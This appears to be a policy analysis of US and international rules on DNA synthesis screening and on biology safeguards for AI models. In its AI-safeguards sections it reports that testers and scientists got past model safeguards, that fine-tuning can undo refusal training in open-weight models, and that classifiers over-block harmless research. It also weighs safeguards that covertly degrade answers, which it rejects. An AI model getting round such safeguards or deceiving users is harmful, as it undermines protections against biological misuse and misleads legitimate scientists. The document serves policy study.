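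In April 2024 the Biden White House made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal life-sciences funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page by ASPR, the preparedness office of HHS. Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). But the system relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance, for instance on a website. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal grants could buy only from suppliers that had done so, according to the centre's companion guide for buyers, *Customers* (2025).

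Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The delay doesn't seem to reflect a dispute between the parties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), notes that five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress had urged the White House in a letter to make screening mandatory, and that Trump's AI Action Plan also included that requirement.

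### What the November 2026 policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening applies to anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, including those who receive it through another institution. They must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". As NTI and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explain, a supplier that wants to qualify must:

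- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep its screening records, including its exchanges with customers, for at least eight years.

Suppliers, manufacturers and outside vendors can meet these requirements jointly, so a small company doesn't have to build its own screening system.

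NIST will write the standards, verify the screeners, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. It will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers.

Under voluntary screening, a supplier can run good software and then ignore its warnings. The new policy's reporting rules address this by having the screener itself report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, so the authorities would hear of a warning even if the supplier ignored it. The supplier must also report any concern it cannot resolve.

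The FBI may receive far more reports than it can use, because most flags will probably be false alarms or involve legitimate scientists. NIST will set standard procedures and deadlines for reporting, and the size of the problem will depend largely on whether those procedures filter out obvious mistakes before investigators see them.

Violating the policy can bring an immediate loss of funding and a ban on receiving federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole research institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from those who defraud it and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf for a share of the money. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their scientists buy, though some may become so cautious that they delay ordinary orders.

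The White House will phase in the policy over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to 王's Chinese summary of the article. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and expects it to make DNA harder to misuse, but he thinks some of its key wording is vague.

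### Buyers outside the policy

Esvelt mainly objects that the policy covers only scientists with federal funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. The policy was intended to reach further, and agencies are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI dismisses this as an aspiration because the policy has no means of enforcing it.

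This gap would matter even if it left out few buyers, because the rules cover scientists with federal grants, who are already among the easiest buyers to identify. They work at known institutions on projects that an agency has reviewed. Someone planning an attack may have no grant, and would then have no duty to use an approved supplier. The policy's effect on that person depends almost entirely on whether suppliers screen customers the rules don't cover.

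Many suppliers will probably screen every order, for commercial reasons. A supplier that wants federally funded customers must set up a verified screening system anyway, and using it for every order may be simpler than sorting buyers by who funds their research. Esvelt hopes suppliers will screen everyone, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous DNA.

But that reasoning fails for a supplier with only private customers, because it gains nothing from joining the approved list. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with those that do not use safeguards. NTI concludes that a rule based on funding can narrow this gap but not close it.

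The public list of approved suppliers will also show anyone which companies are not on it. An unlisted company may still screen its orders, but publishing the list conflicts with the aim of keeping attackers unsure which suppliers screen. Monrad and colleagues restated that aim the day after the policy came out.

Esvelt also objects to the minimum length, because someone could buy many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers. The new minimum is much stricter than the 2024 framework's 200 nucleotides, but no minimum length prevents a customer from splitting an order. If a few verified screeners serve many suppliers, they could notice related orders, provided the rules let them compare one company's customers with another's.

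The policy also exempts benchtop synthesizers already in use. This is less dangerous than exempting new machines would be, because older ones generally make shorter pieces of DNA, but it gives owners a reason to keep old machines running.

### Money, staff and the next administration

Almost every part of the policy depends on NIST. Suppliers cannot qualify until NIST has verified some screeners, and NIST cannot verify them until it has written the standards. It also has to settle questions that specialists still disagree about, such as which genes from a regulated pathogen are dangerous.

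The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST must do a great deal of work in a short time without knowing whether the money will come. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to either postpone the deadline or limit grantees to a very short list of suppliers. Postponement seems more likely, given how late the policy itself was. A delay of a few months would do little harm, but suppliers would have less reason to invest in better systems in the meantime.

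Esvelt expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for the biosafety officers who oversee university laboratories. Suppliers already ask these officers to confirm that a customer's project is genuine, and an institution that could lose its funding over one bad purchase will want them to check more orders.

The strongest practical argument for putting screening into law is that a future administration could revise or drop the policy, which calls for a review at least every four years. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (July 2025) warned of "policy whiplash between administrations", which would make companies less willing to pay for systems that the next president might not require. For example, a new president ordered the replacement of the 2024 framework just over a year after its release.

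ARI says Congress should make the duty to screen permanent and create a process for updating the technical rules without new legislation. This would address the usual objection to a law, which is that it is hard to update while DNA synthesis and AI are changing quickly. If Congress had written the 200-nucleotide standard into law, suppliers might still be using it. Congress can avoid this problem by leaving details such as the minimum sequence length for screening to a regulator.

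Congress could also wait. The Congressional Research Service lists deferring to the executive branch as one option, along with overseeing how agencies carry out the new policy. By late 2027 there should be some evidence of how many suppliers joined and how well NIST's tests worked. But little of that evidence will cover suppliers that sell only to private buyers, since they have no reason to take part. NIST also needs to develop its standards whether or not Congress acts, so passing a law sooner would waste little of that work.

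### A law for every supplier

In June 2026, four AI chief executives signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening both for orders of synthetic nucleic acids and for the machines that make them. The letter called for a single national standard and action in the current session, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Other signers included former White House officials and some members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

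AI companies give up little by supporting rules for another industry, and such rules could ease some of the pressure to regulate their own. The Congressional Research Service observes that the new screening policy already puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design software. Support from DNA companies is stronger evidence that a law is workable, because they would have to carry out the checks. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market.

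Suppliers that already screen orders also have something to gain from a law, because it would impose the same costs on rivals that now undercut them. Large companies can usually absorb those costs more easily than small ones. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of a screening law. She also recommends expanding the American industry that screens orders for suppliers. This could reduce the advantage of large companies, because a small supplier could pay for each check instead of hiring its own specialists.

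Congress has two main bills to work from, both with support from Republicans and Democrats. The Senate's is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and would direct federal agencies to set up a national framework, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article that supports it. The House's is H.R. 10197. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants their sponsors to merge them. Its proposal differs from the existing policies mainly in who must comply and who makes the rules:

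| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Merged law proposed by NTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | All suppliers, resellers and benchtop manufacturers |
| Proof that a supplier screens | Its own declaration | Use of a NIST-verified screener and a place on a government list | Compliance with Commerce Department rules, using screeners tested by NIST |
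| Benchtop synthesizers | Covers their sale | Covers their sale and the jobs that new machines run | Covers all manufacturers |
| Updates | At the administration's discretion | Review at least every four years | Binding rules within a year, then a review every two years |

The Commerce Department is a reasonable choice of regulator because it already includes NIST and enforces many of the country's export controls. HHS knows more about pathogens, but its influence over laboratories comes largely from research grants, and a general law is meant to cover laboratories that don't receive those grants as well. NTI also wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

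A general law would need different penalties too. Losing federal funding is a serious threat to a university, but not to a supplier or customer that receives none. Fines or a ban on selling DNA would affect such companies and would penalize the supplier that failed to screen. Regulators would still have to distinguish a supplier that skipped the checks from one whose approved software missed an unfamiliar design. Punishing both equally would encourage suppliers to refuse any difficult order, including many from vaccine developers.

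States could act if Congress does not. California's Assembly Bill 1864 proposed similar requirements within the state. *The Scientist*'s article praises California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to evade, since a customer could order from another state. That is a good reason not to rely on state laws permanently. In the short term, though, a large state's law might lead more suppliers to support a federal one, because they would rather follow one set of rules than several.

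As of mid-November 2026, neither federal bill had become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, so the letter's request for action this session will probably go unmet. NTI now wants a merged bill to pass early in the next Congress. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock and the limits of American jurisdiction among the remaining difficulties.

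### Suppliers abroad

Gronvall objects that the new policy has force only inside the United States, which has about a quarter of the companies that sell gene-length DNA. The previous section's simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If companies screened only where the law made them, and half of all attackers stopped after a refusal, an attacker's chance of getting the DNA would be:

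- 87% if only the United States required screening;
- 81% if the European Union did too;
- 55% if China joined them.

The real chances should be lower, because many companies screen voluntarily and an order from abroad may be slower or easier to notice. But the pattern shows why a national law is not enough by itself, even if every domestic supplier obeys it.

The European Commission included screening in the Biotech Act that it proposed in December 2025. ARI calls the act "must-pass" legislation, a status that improves the chances that the screening rules will survive. As an EU regulation, the act would apply directly in all 27 member states without separate national laws, but the European Parliament and the national governments must first agree on it. Britain began with voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024. Hopkins compares American policy with initiatives in the EU, Britain and New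 Zealand.

She thinks American rules could spread through trade instead of treaties. A foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded American scientists must meet the new standard, and once it has paid for a screening system, it may use that system for customers elsewhere too. This partly answers Gronvall's objection, because the policy can change how foreign companies behave even though it has no legal force in their countries.

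The incentive is strongest for large exporters and weakest for small companies that sell only in their own country. A law covering all sales to American customers would add some pressure, since a foreign company could lose private American buyers as well as funded ones. But American officials would struggle to punish a company with no staff or property in the United States, and they could do nothing about DNA that never enters the country.

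Common standards would make it easier for other governments to adopt similar rules. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with the standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so that a supplier could satisfy several countries with one system. For now, a supplier that meets only the ISO standard would not meet American rules, because the standard leaves out RNA.

### What laboratories may make

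Screening limits who can buy DNA, while other rules govern what laboratories do with it. The United States has no overarching biological safety law with enforceable penalties outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service describes the remaining oversight as a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance that depends on the experiment and the organism.

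The White House tightened part of this in July 2026 with its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which also stems from Executive Order 14292. The policy covers "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote that the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, including research abroad without proper oversight. He also wrote that the whole biomedical field must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting them, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

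How the policy treats AI work depends on whether anyone plans to make the organism. It does not prohibit a team from training a model that can propose changes to a virus, or even design new biological agents, unless the team involves an "entity of concern", such as a country that the government considers a threat. The policy applies if the team plans to build one of the designs and the result would meet the definition of dangerous gain of function.

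The argument for restricting physical work but not computational work is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and may not work. The AI models that produce such designs also help scientists develop vaccines and drugs, so a ban on computational work would stop much useful research to prevent a small amount of dangerous research. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because training a model needs no pathogen, no special laboratory and often no grant.

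The argument against drawing the line at construction is that designs and software are easy to copy. A responsible team may never build what its model proposes, but someone else could build it in a laboratory that ignores the policy. The exception for entities of concern offers limited protection if the team publishes its model, because people in the excluded country can then download it. This approach also relies more on DNA screening, which is weakest against designs unlike any known threat.

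In August 2026 NIH proposed a third set of rules, a biosafety policy to replace guidelines it first issued nearly 50 years ago. The current guidelines deal with recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, while the new policy would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the policy would also strengthen the institutional biosafety committees that review experiments at universities and other research centres. The public comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH has promised further guidance to help institutions comply.

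These changes would give each institution's safety staff more responsibility just as the screening policy adds to their work. Cutting paperwork could matter as much as the new powers, because a committee that spends less time on harmless experiments would have more time for dangerous ones. But unless institutions hire more people, they may document risks more thoroughly without examining them any better.

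Privately funded laboratories remain the hardest to regulate. The government cannot threaten to withdraw funding from laboratories it does not fund, and the Select Agent Program covers only those that handle listed pathogens and toxins. Executive Order 14292 asked officials for legislative proposals, which suggests that the White House knew its existing powers might not be enough. A Senate bill, S. 4363, would have the next national biodefence assessment examine the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the laws that govern it, so any new duties for private laboratories would have to wait for later legislation.

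## Safeguards on closed AI models, and rules for their developers

People who want policy to focus on AI services argue first that the company running a chatbot can see the questions a customer asked before ordering DNA, while a DNA supplier sees only the order. A few companies run the most capable closed models, so their safeguards cover everyone who uses those models, and the companies can change the safeguards quickly. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its main biology filter over several weeks in 2026, while the White House published its DNA policy 15 months late.

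This approach's main weakness is that it works only while the best models stay closed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an inventory of safeguards by an industry body of leading AI developers, one company's safeguards may become obsolete if others train equally capable models without any. Open-weight models are the obvious example. AI companies also tend to know less about their users than DNA suppliers know about customers who order part of a pathogen, because most AI users never have to explain who they are or what they are working on.

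### What each layer can stop

Developers can remove hazardous documents from the data before training a model. Software finds these documents by searching for certain terms or by learning to recognise dangerous material. A model cannot reveal what it never learned, however someone words the request. But much of the same knowledge helps scientists develop vaccines, and a model can sometimes work out a missing fact from harmless material, or may look it up if it has internet access. Some developers have also tried to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to restore it with fairly little effort.

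The next layer is training the model to refuse. Developers show it examples of good refusals and good answers, then reward the kinds of response that human or AI reviewers prefer. This stops most casual requests and needs no separate system running alongside the model. However, the model still has the knowledge, so it may answer a request that its developers did not foresee.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check users' requests, the main model's answers or both, without depending on the main model's judgement. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which biology content to allow, then uses it to produce training examples for the classifier. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. The user still gets a reply, but without Fable 5's full knowledge of biology.

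This fallback reduces the danger but does not remove it, because Anthropic treats Opus 5 as capable of helping with known biological or chemical weapons. Opus 5 therefore needs its own safeguards.

Anthropic also has to decide how cautious the classifier should be. It deliberately sets the classifier to block some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised dangerous requests but also blocks more students, doctors and scientists. Anthropic can narrow the margin without letting more dangerous requests through only if it improves the classifier.

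A classifier may not flag any single request even when the whole series is worrying. Companies can monitor accounts for such patterns over days or weeks, then investigate, warn the user or close the account. Monitoring works less well if someone uses several accounts or several companies' models, just as a DNA supplier may not notice an order split among several suppliers. It also raises privacy concerns, because a legitimate virologist may ask about dangerous pathogens every day. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan added a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and a process for fixing them quickly.

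Some proposed safeguards would deceive the user. A developer could train a model on false instructions for dangerous work, or have it quietly give worse answers to users flagged as suspicious. An attacker might then waste months, whereas one who was refused would know at once to try elsewhere. But a wrongly flagged scientist might also waste months, or get hurt. Since these systems still wrongly flag many legitimate researchers, an open refusal seems much safer.

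Companies do not all use the same layers. In July 2025, refusal training and automated monitoring were the only safeguards that every member of the Frontier Model Forum had included in its published safety framework. Some members also listed data filtering, specially trained classifiers or account monitoring.

### How well the safeguards work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known test of classifiers, which used 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get dangerous information out of a model. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by about 24%. The improvement was large and the drawbacks were modest, but a fixed set of prompts does not capture how a determined person can keep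 changing their approach.

Outside testers have found that safeguards are improving but still fail. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These testers were specialists, so a beginner might take far longer or never succeed. Seven hours of work would put off many people, but it would be a small part of a project lasting months.

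Safeguards that rarely fail also offer limited protection if people can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, independent of the others, someone who tries 20 times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If each blocked attempt also has a 50% chance of getting the user permanently banned, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 8%, even with no other limit on the number of tries. Real attempts are not independent, and one useful answer is far from enough to make a virus, but the example shows why blocking requests works much better when the company also acts against accounts.

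Evidence from ordinary use is less encouraging. In the computer-based study, most novices who used AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards of mid-2025 models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its safeguards, though it did not claim they meant harm.

Newer safeguards are stricter, which has made the models less useful to honest users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes users whose sessions stopped partway through harmless tasks before the August update. After the update, Fable 5 could explain laboratory results and symptoms and help medical staff with more of their work, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

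Anthropic measured how much the update reduced biology fallbacks, but its announcement doesn't include how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders need both numbers to tell whether the classifier became more accurate or merely more permissive. Tests that compare models' refusal rates have the same problem, because they don't show which company's models refuse the right requests.

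### Fuller access for verified biologists

Biology is hard to filter because helpful and harmful projects can require the same work. Anthropic's example is captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A question about that venom could come from a drug developer or a poisoner. If both use the same words, even a better classifier cannot always tell them apart, so knowing who is asking may help more than improving the classifier.

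Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The programme also gives them versions of the Opus and Sonnet models that answer more biology questions.

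This approach has developed quickly. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum classed identity checks for AI users as experimental or proposed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as "limited to a small set of vetted organizations". By November 2026 organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a programme that Anthropic had recently expanded.

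Verified access should help most against untrained people and strangers with false stories. It does less to stop a trained scientist who has a real job and bad intentions, and could give that person a better tool. Accounts can also be stolen. A verified account therefore still needs monitoring, and the organisation holding it should know which of its staff use it.

The checks can also exclude genuine scientists who lack the usual paperwork. DNA suppliers already encounter such scientists, and AI companies will too. With the shared credential that IFP proposes, AI companies would not have to learn separately how to check biologists.

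### Deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards

Companies generally add biological safeguards when tests suggest that a model has reached a certain ability level. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, according to the model's September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In November, it judged that the more capable Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

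Anthropic has changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. An earlier version described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. Version 3.3 describes one that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new threshold is harder to meet, because a model could greatly help an expert team without being able to replace the best specialist in the world.

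The tests for CB-2 rely heavily on expert opinion. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to complete a research task. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

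The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that had little to do with the problem. No report from any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The results are consistent with the model making capable people much faster without replacing their judgement, which is roughly the difference between the old and new wording of CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its mind. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden leap in ability before it happened. Gradual improvement is also a serious problem for any system of thresholds, because a company can keep concluding that little has changed when each model is only slightly better than the last, even after many small steps have added up to a large one.

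MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, raises the related concern that most of Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 comes from exercises that need many people. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Exercises with people are more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow and small, and other researchers cannot easily repeat them.

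Developers can add safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections without being sure that the model needed them. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that the company also introduced protections against chemical and biological weapons for Mythos 5, despite concluding that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. The article argues that uncertain measurements otherwise push companies towards deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and it suggests intermediate warning levels. These would also make it easier to see when a company's model was approaching a threshold.

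Anthropic has moved away from yes-or-no decisions. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's policy, explains that the third version, adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on regular reports about the combined risk from all its models. This approach is more realistic now that models pass so many of the older tests. But a general judgement that risk is low gives outsiders less to check than a promise to act at a stated point.

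The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model has "High" biological capability if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training to create known threats. It has "Critical" capability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without firm evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage of use.

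OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds are similar, but their higher ones would cover different models. A system that could make a known pathogen by itself would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it might not meet Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which requires a novel weapon. Governments that want to compare companies would need a common definition.

### Voluntary promises and law

The Belfer Center describes safeguards on the most advanced models as "mostly voluntary". Defenders of voluntary safeguards argue that companies know their models best and can respond to a new weakness within days, whereas a detailed law could keep requiring outdated safeguards for years. The rapid changes to Fable 5's classifier support the point about speed.

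A company that writes its own rules can also relax them. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 as its models were becoming more capable, and OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Such changes can cause problems even when made in good faith. Strict safeguards drive away some paying customers, while the benefit of preventing an epidemic goes mostly to people who are not customers.

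Anthropic called for legislation in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June and addressed mainly to the US federal government. The company said it was more confident in some of its proposals than in others. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would require independent safety tests and let the government delay or block a release that posed a catastrophic risk, including from biological weapons. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

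President Trump was then urging Congress to replace state AI rules with a federal law. Anthropic opposed blocking state rules unless the federal law was "rigorous" about catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Anthropic would gain from rules that held its competitors to safeguards it already uses, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Independent tests would also let others challenge Anthropic's own judgements about CB-2.

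By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force, New York's were about to take effect, and Congress had three main proposals before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares these proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Measure | What it would do about biological risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
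| New York's RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks; the voluntary code names biological weapons among them | Duties in force since August 2025, with EU enforcement since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Proposed in the House |
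| MONITOR Act | Would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models | Discussion draft |

The state laws mainly make companies' own promises legally binding. Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its published plan can face a fine of up to $1 million, but the law does not say how good the plan must be. The law still helps because a company can no longer quietly abandon a safeguard it has advertised. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and bad publicity may worry these companies more.

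The EU's rules go further, because developers must reduce the risk and can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover if they do not. Signing the code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that their safeguards are adequate. A company that improves a model's safeguards for European customers may well use them everywhere, since running two systems costs more than running one.

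Only the federal proposals would let American officials stop a release because of its biological risk. The MONITOR Act is the most cautious of them because a developer would have to wait for approval. That would prevent harm from a model that officials correctly judged dangerous, but it could also delay useful medical tools while a new agency learned its job. The FRONTIER Act would leave companies freer to release models, which makes its evaluations more important. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could follow a model throughout its development and might notice gradual progress that a single test before release would miss. But most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and companies may release several generations of models in that time. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

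All of these measures need skilled evaluators. A regulator could take over the decision about whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, but it would face the same uncertain evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have. Unlike those companies, it would not lose money by deciding that a model was too dangerous. A rule based on computing power can miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train them with less, and specialised biology models can also fall well below the limits.

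### Who should pay for the harm

Some people would rather make developers liable for damage than have officials approve their safeguards. A company that expected to pay for the harm its model caused would have a reason to look for the best precautions, including ones no regulator had thought of. Insurers would have a reason to check developers' precautions, and could charge careless developers more.

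The threat of a lawsuit would reflect only a small part of the possible harm from an epidemic. Righetti's estimates imply 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which would cost nearly $12 trillion at the value he puts on lives lost. A company worth $1 trillion could pay less than a tenth of that before going bankrupt.

Proving responsibility would be difficult too. Victims would have to trace the outbreak to a person, find out what that person had asked an AI model, and show that the answers made a difference. The attacker might also have used textbooks, colleagues and several companies' models. Courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier liable for someone else's crime, though they may do so if the supplier should have foreseen it. A developer that has published a threshold for help with biological weapons would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

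In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses harm too large for a developer to pay for. He proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, and that developers carry liability insurance. Companies would then have to pay for weak safeguards while they still could, and before millions of people had died. But there may be few such cases in biology, because a failed attempt often harms nobody and may never be discovered.

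The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. This fits an AI agent that does damage without being told to, but it fits less well when a person deliberately uses a chatbot to plan an attack, because the harmful act is then mostly the user's. Unless Congress made the bill explicitly cover such misuse, courts would have to decide whether it applied.

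Opponents of liability worry that it would lead companies to refuse even more biology questions. The concern is reasonable, since a developer could be sued over one dangerous answer but probably not for withholding many useful ones. Congress could reduce this pressure by protecting companies from liability if they met a recognised safety standard, including for the access they gave to verified scientists. But if the standard required little more than a published plan, companies could do the minimum and leave the public to bear the risk and pay for any harm.

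## Open-weight models and specialised biology models

Classifiers, account bans and other safeguards that run on a developer's service stop working once people can download a model and run it on their own computers. Users can switch off the software that checks requests, and a little extra training is often enough to undo a model's training to refuse. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models are therefore the hardest case for policies that try to lower biological risk by making AI models safer.

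A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Google added new checks to its closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro during three months of testing. Refusals of dangerous biology prompts rose by almost 30%, and the model answered harmless ones as readily as before. Google could add these checks because requests to Gemini pass through its own service.

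### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. The gap has shown no clear trend since 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind.

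Others have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses its own index of general ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
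|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model in December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model in December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

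The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. The true gap may therefore be longer than the headline figures.

None of these estimates is specific to biology, and neither is SecureBio's estimate of about four months. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. If the same range of lags applies in biology, an open-weight model would match that score between roughly August 2026 and February 2027. Open-weight models have probably met the condition behind the 1.5% forecast, since o3 met it in April 2025 and even with a ten-month lag they would have caught up by early 2026.

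### How long closed safeguards can hold

A safeguard on a new closed model keeps its abilities from people who would misuse them until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. That currently seems to take three to ten months. After that, the safeguard still stops people who use only the best-known chatbots, but not those willing to switch models.

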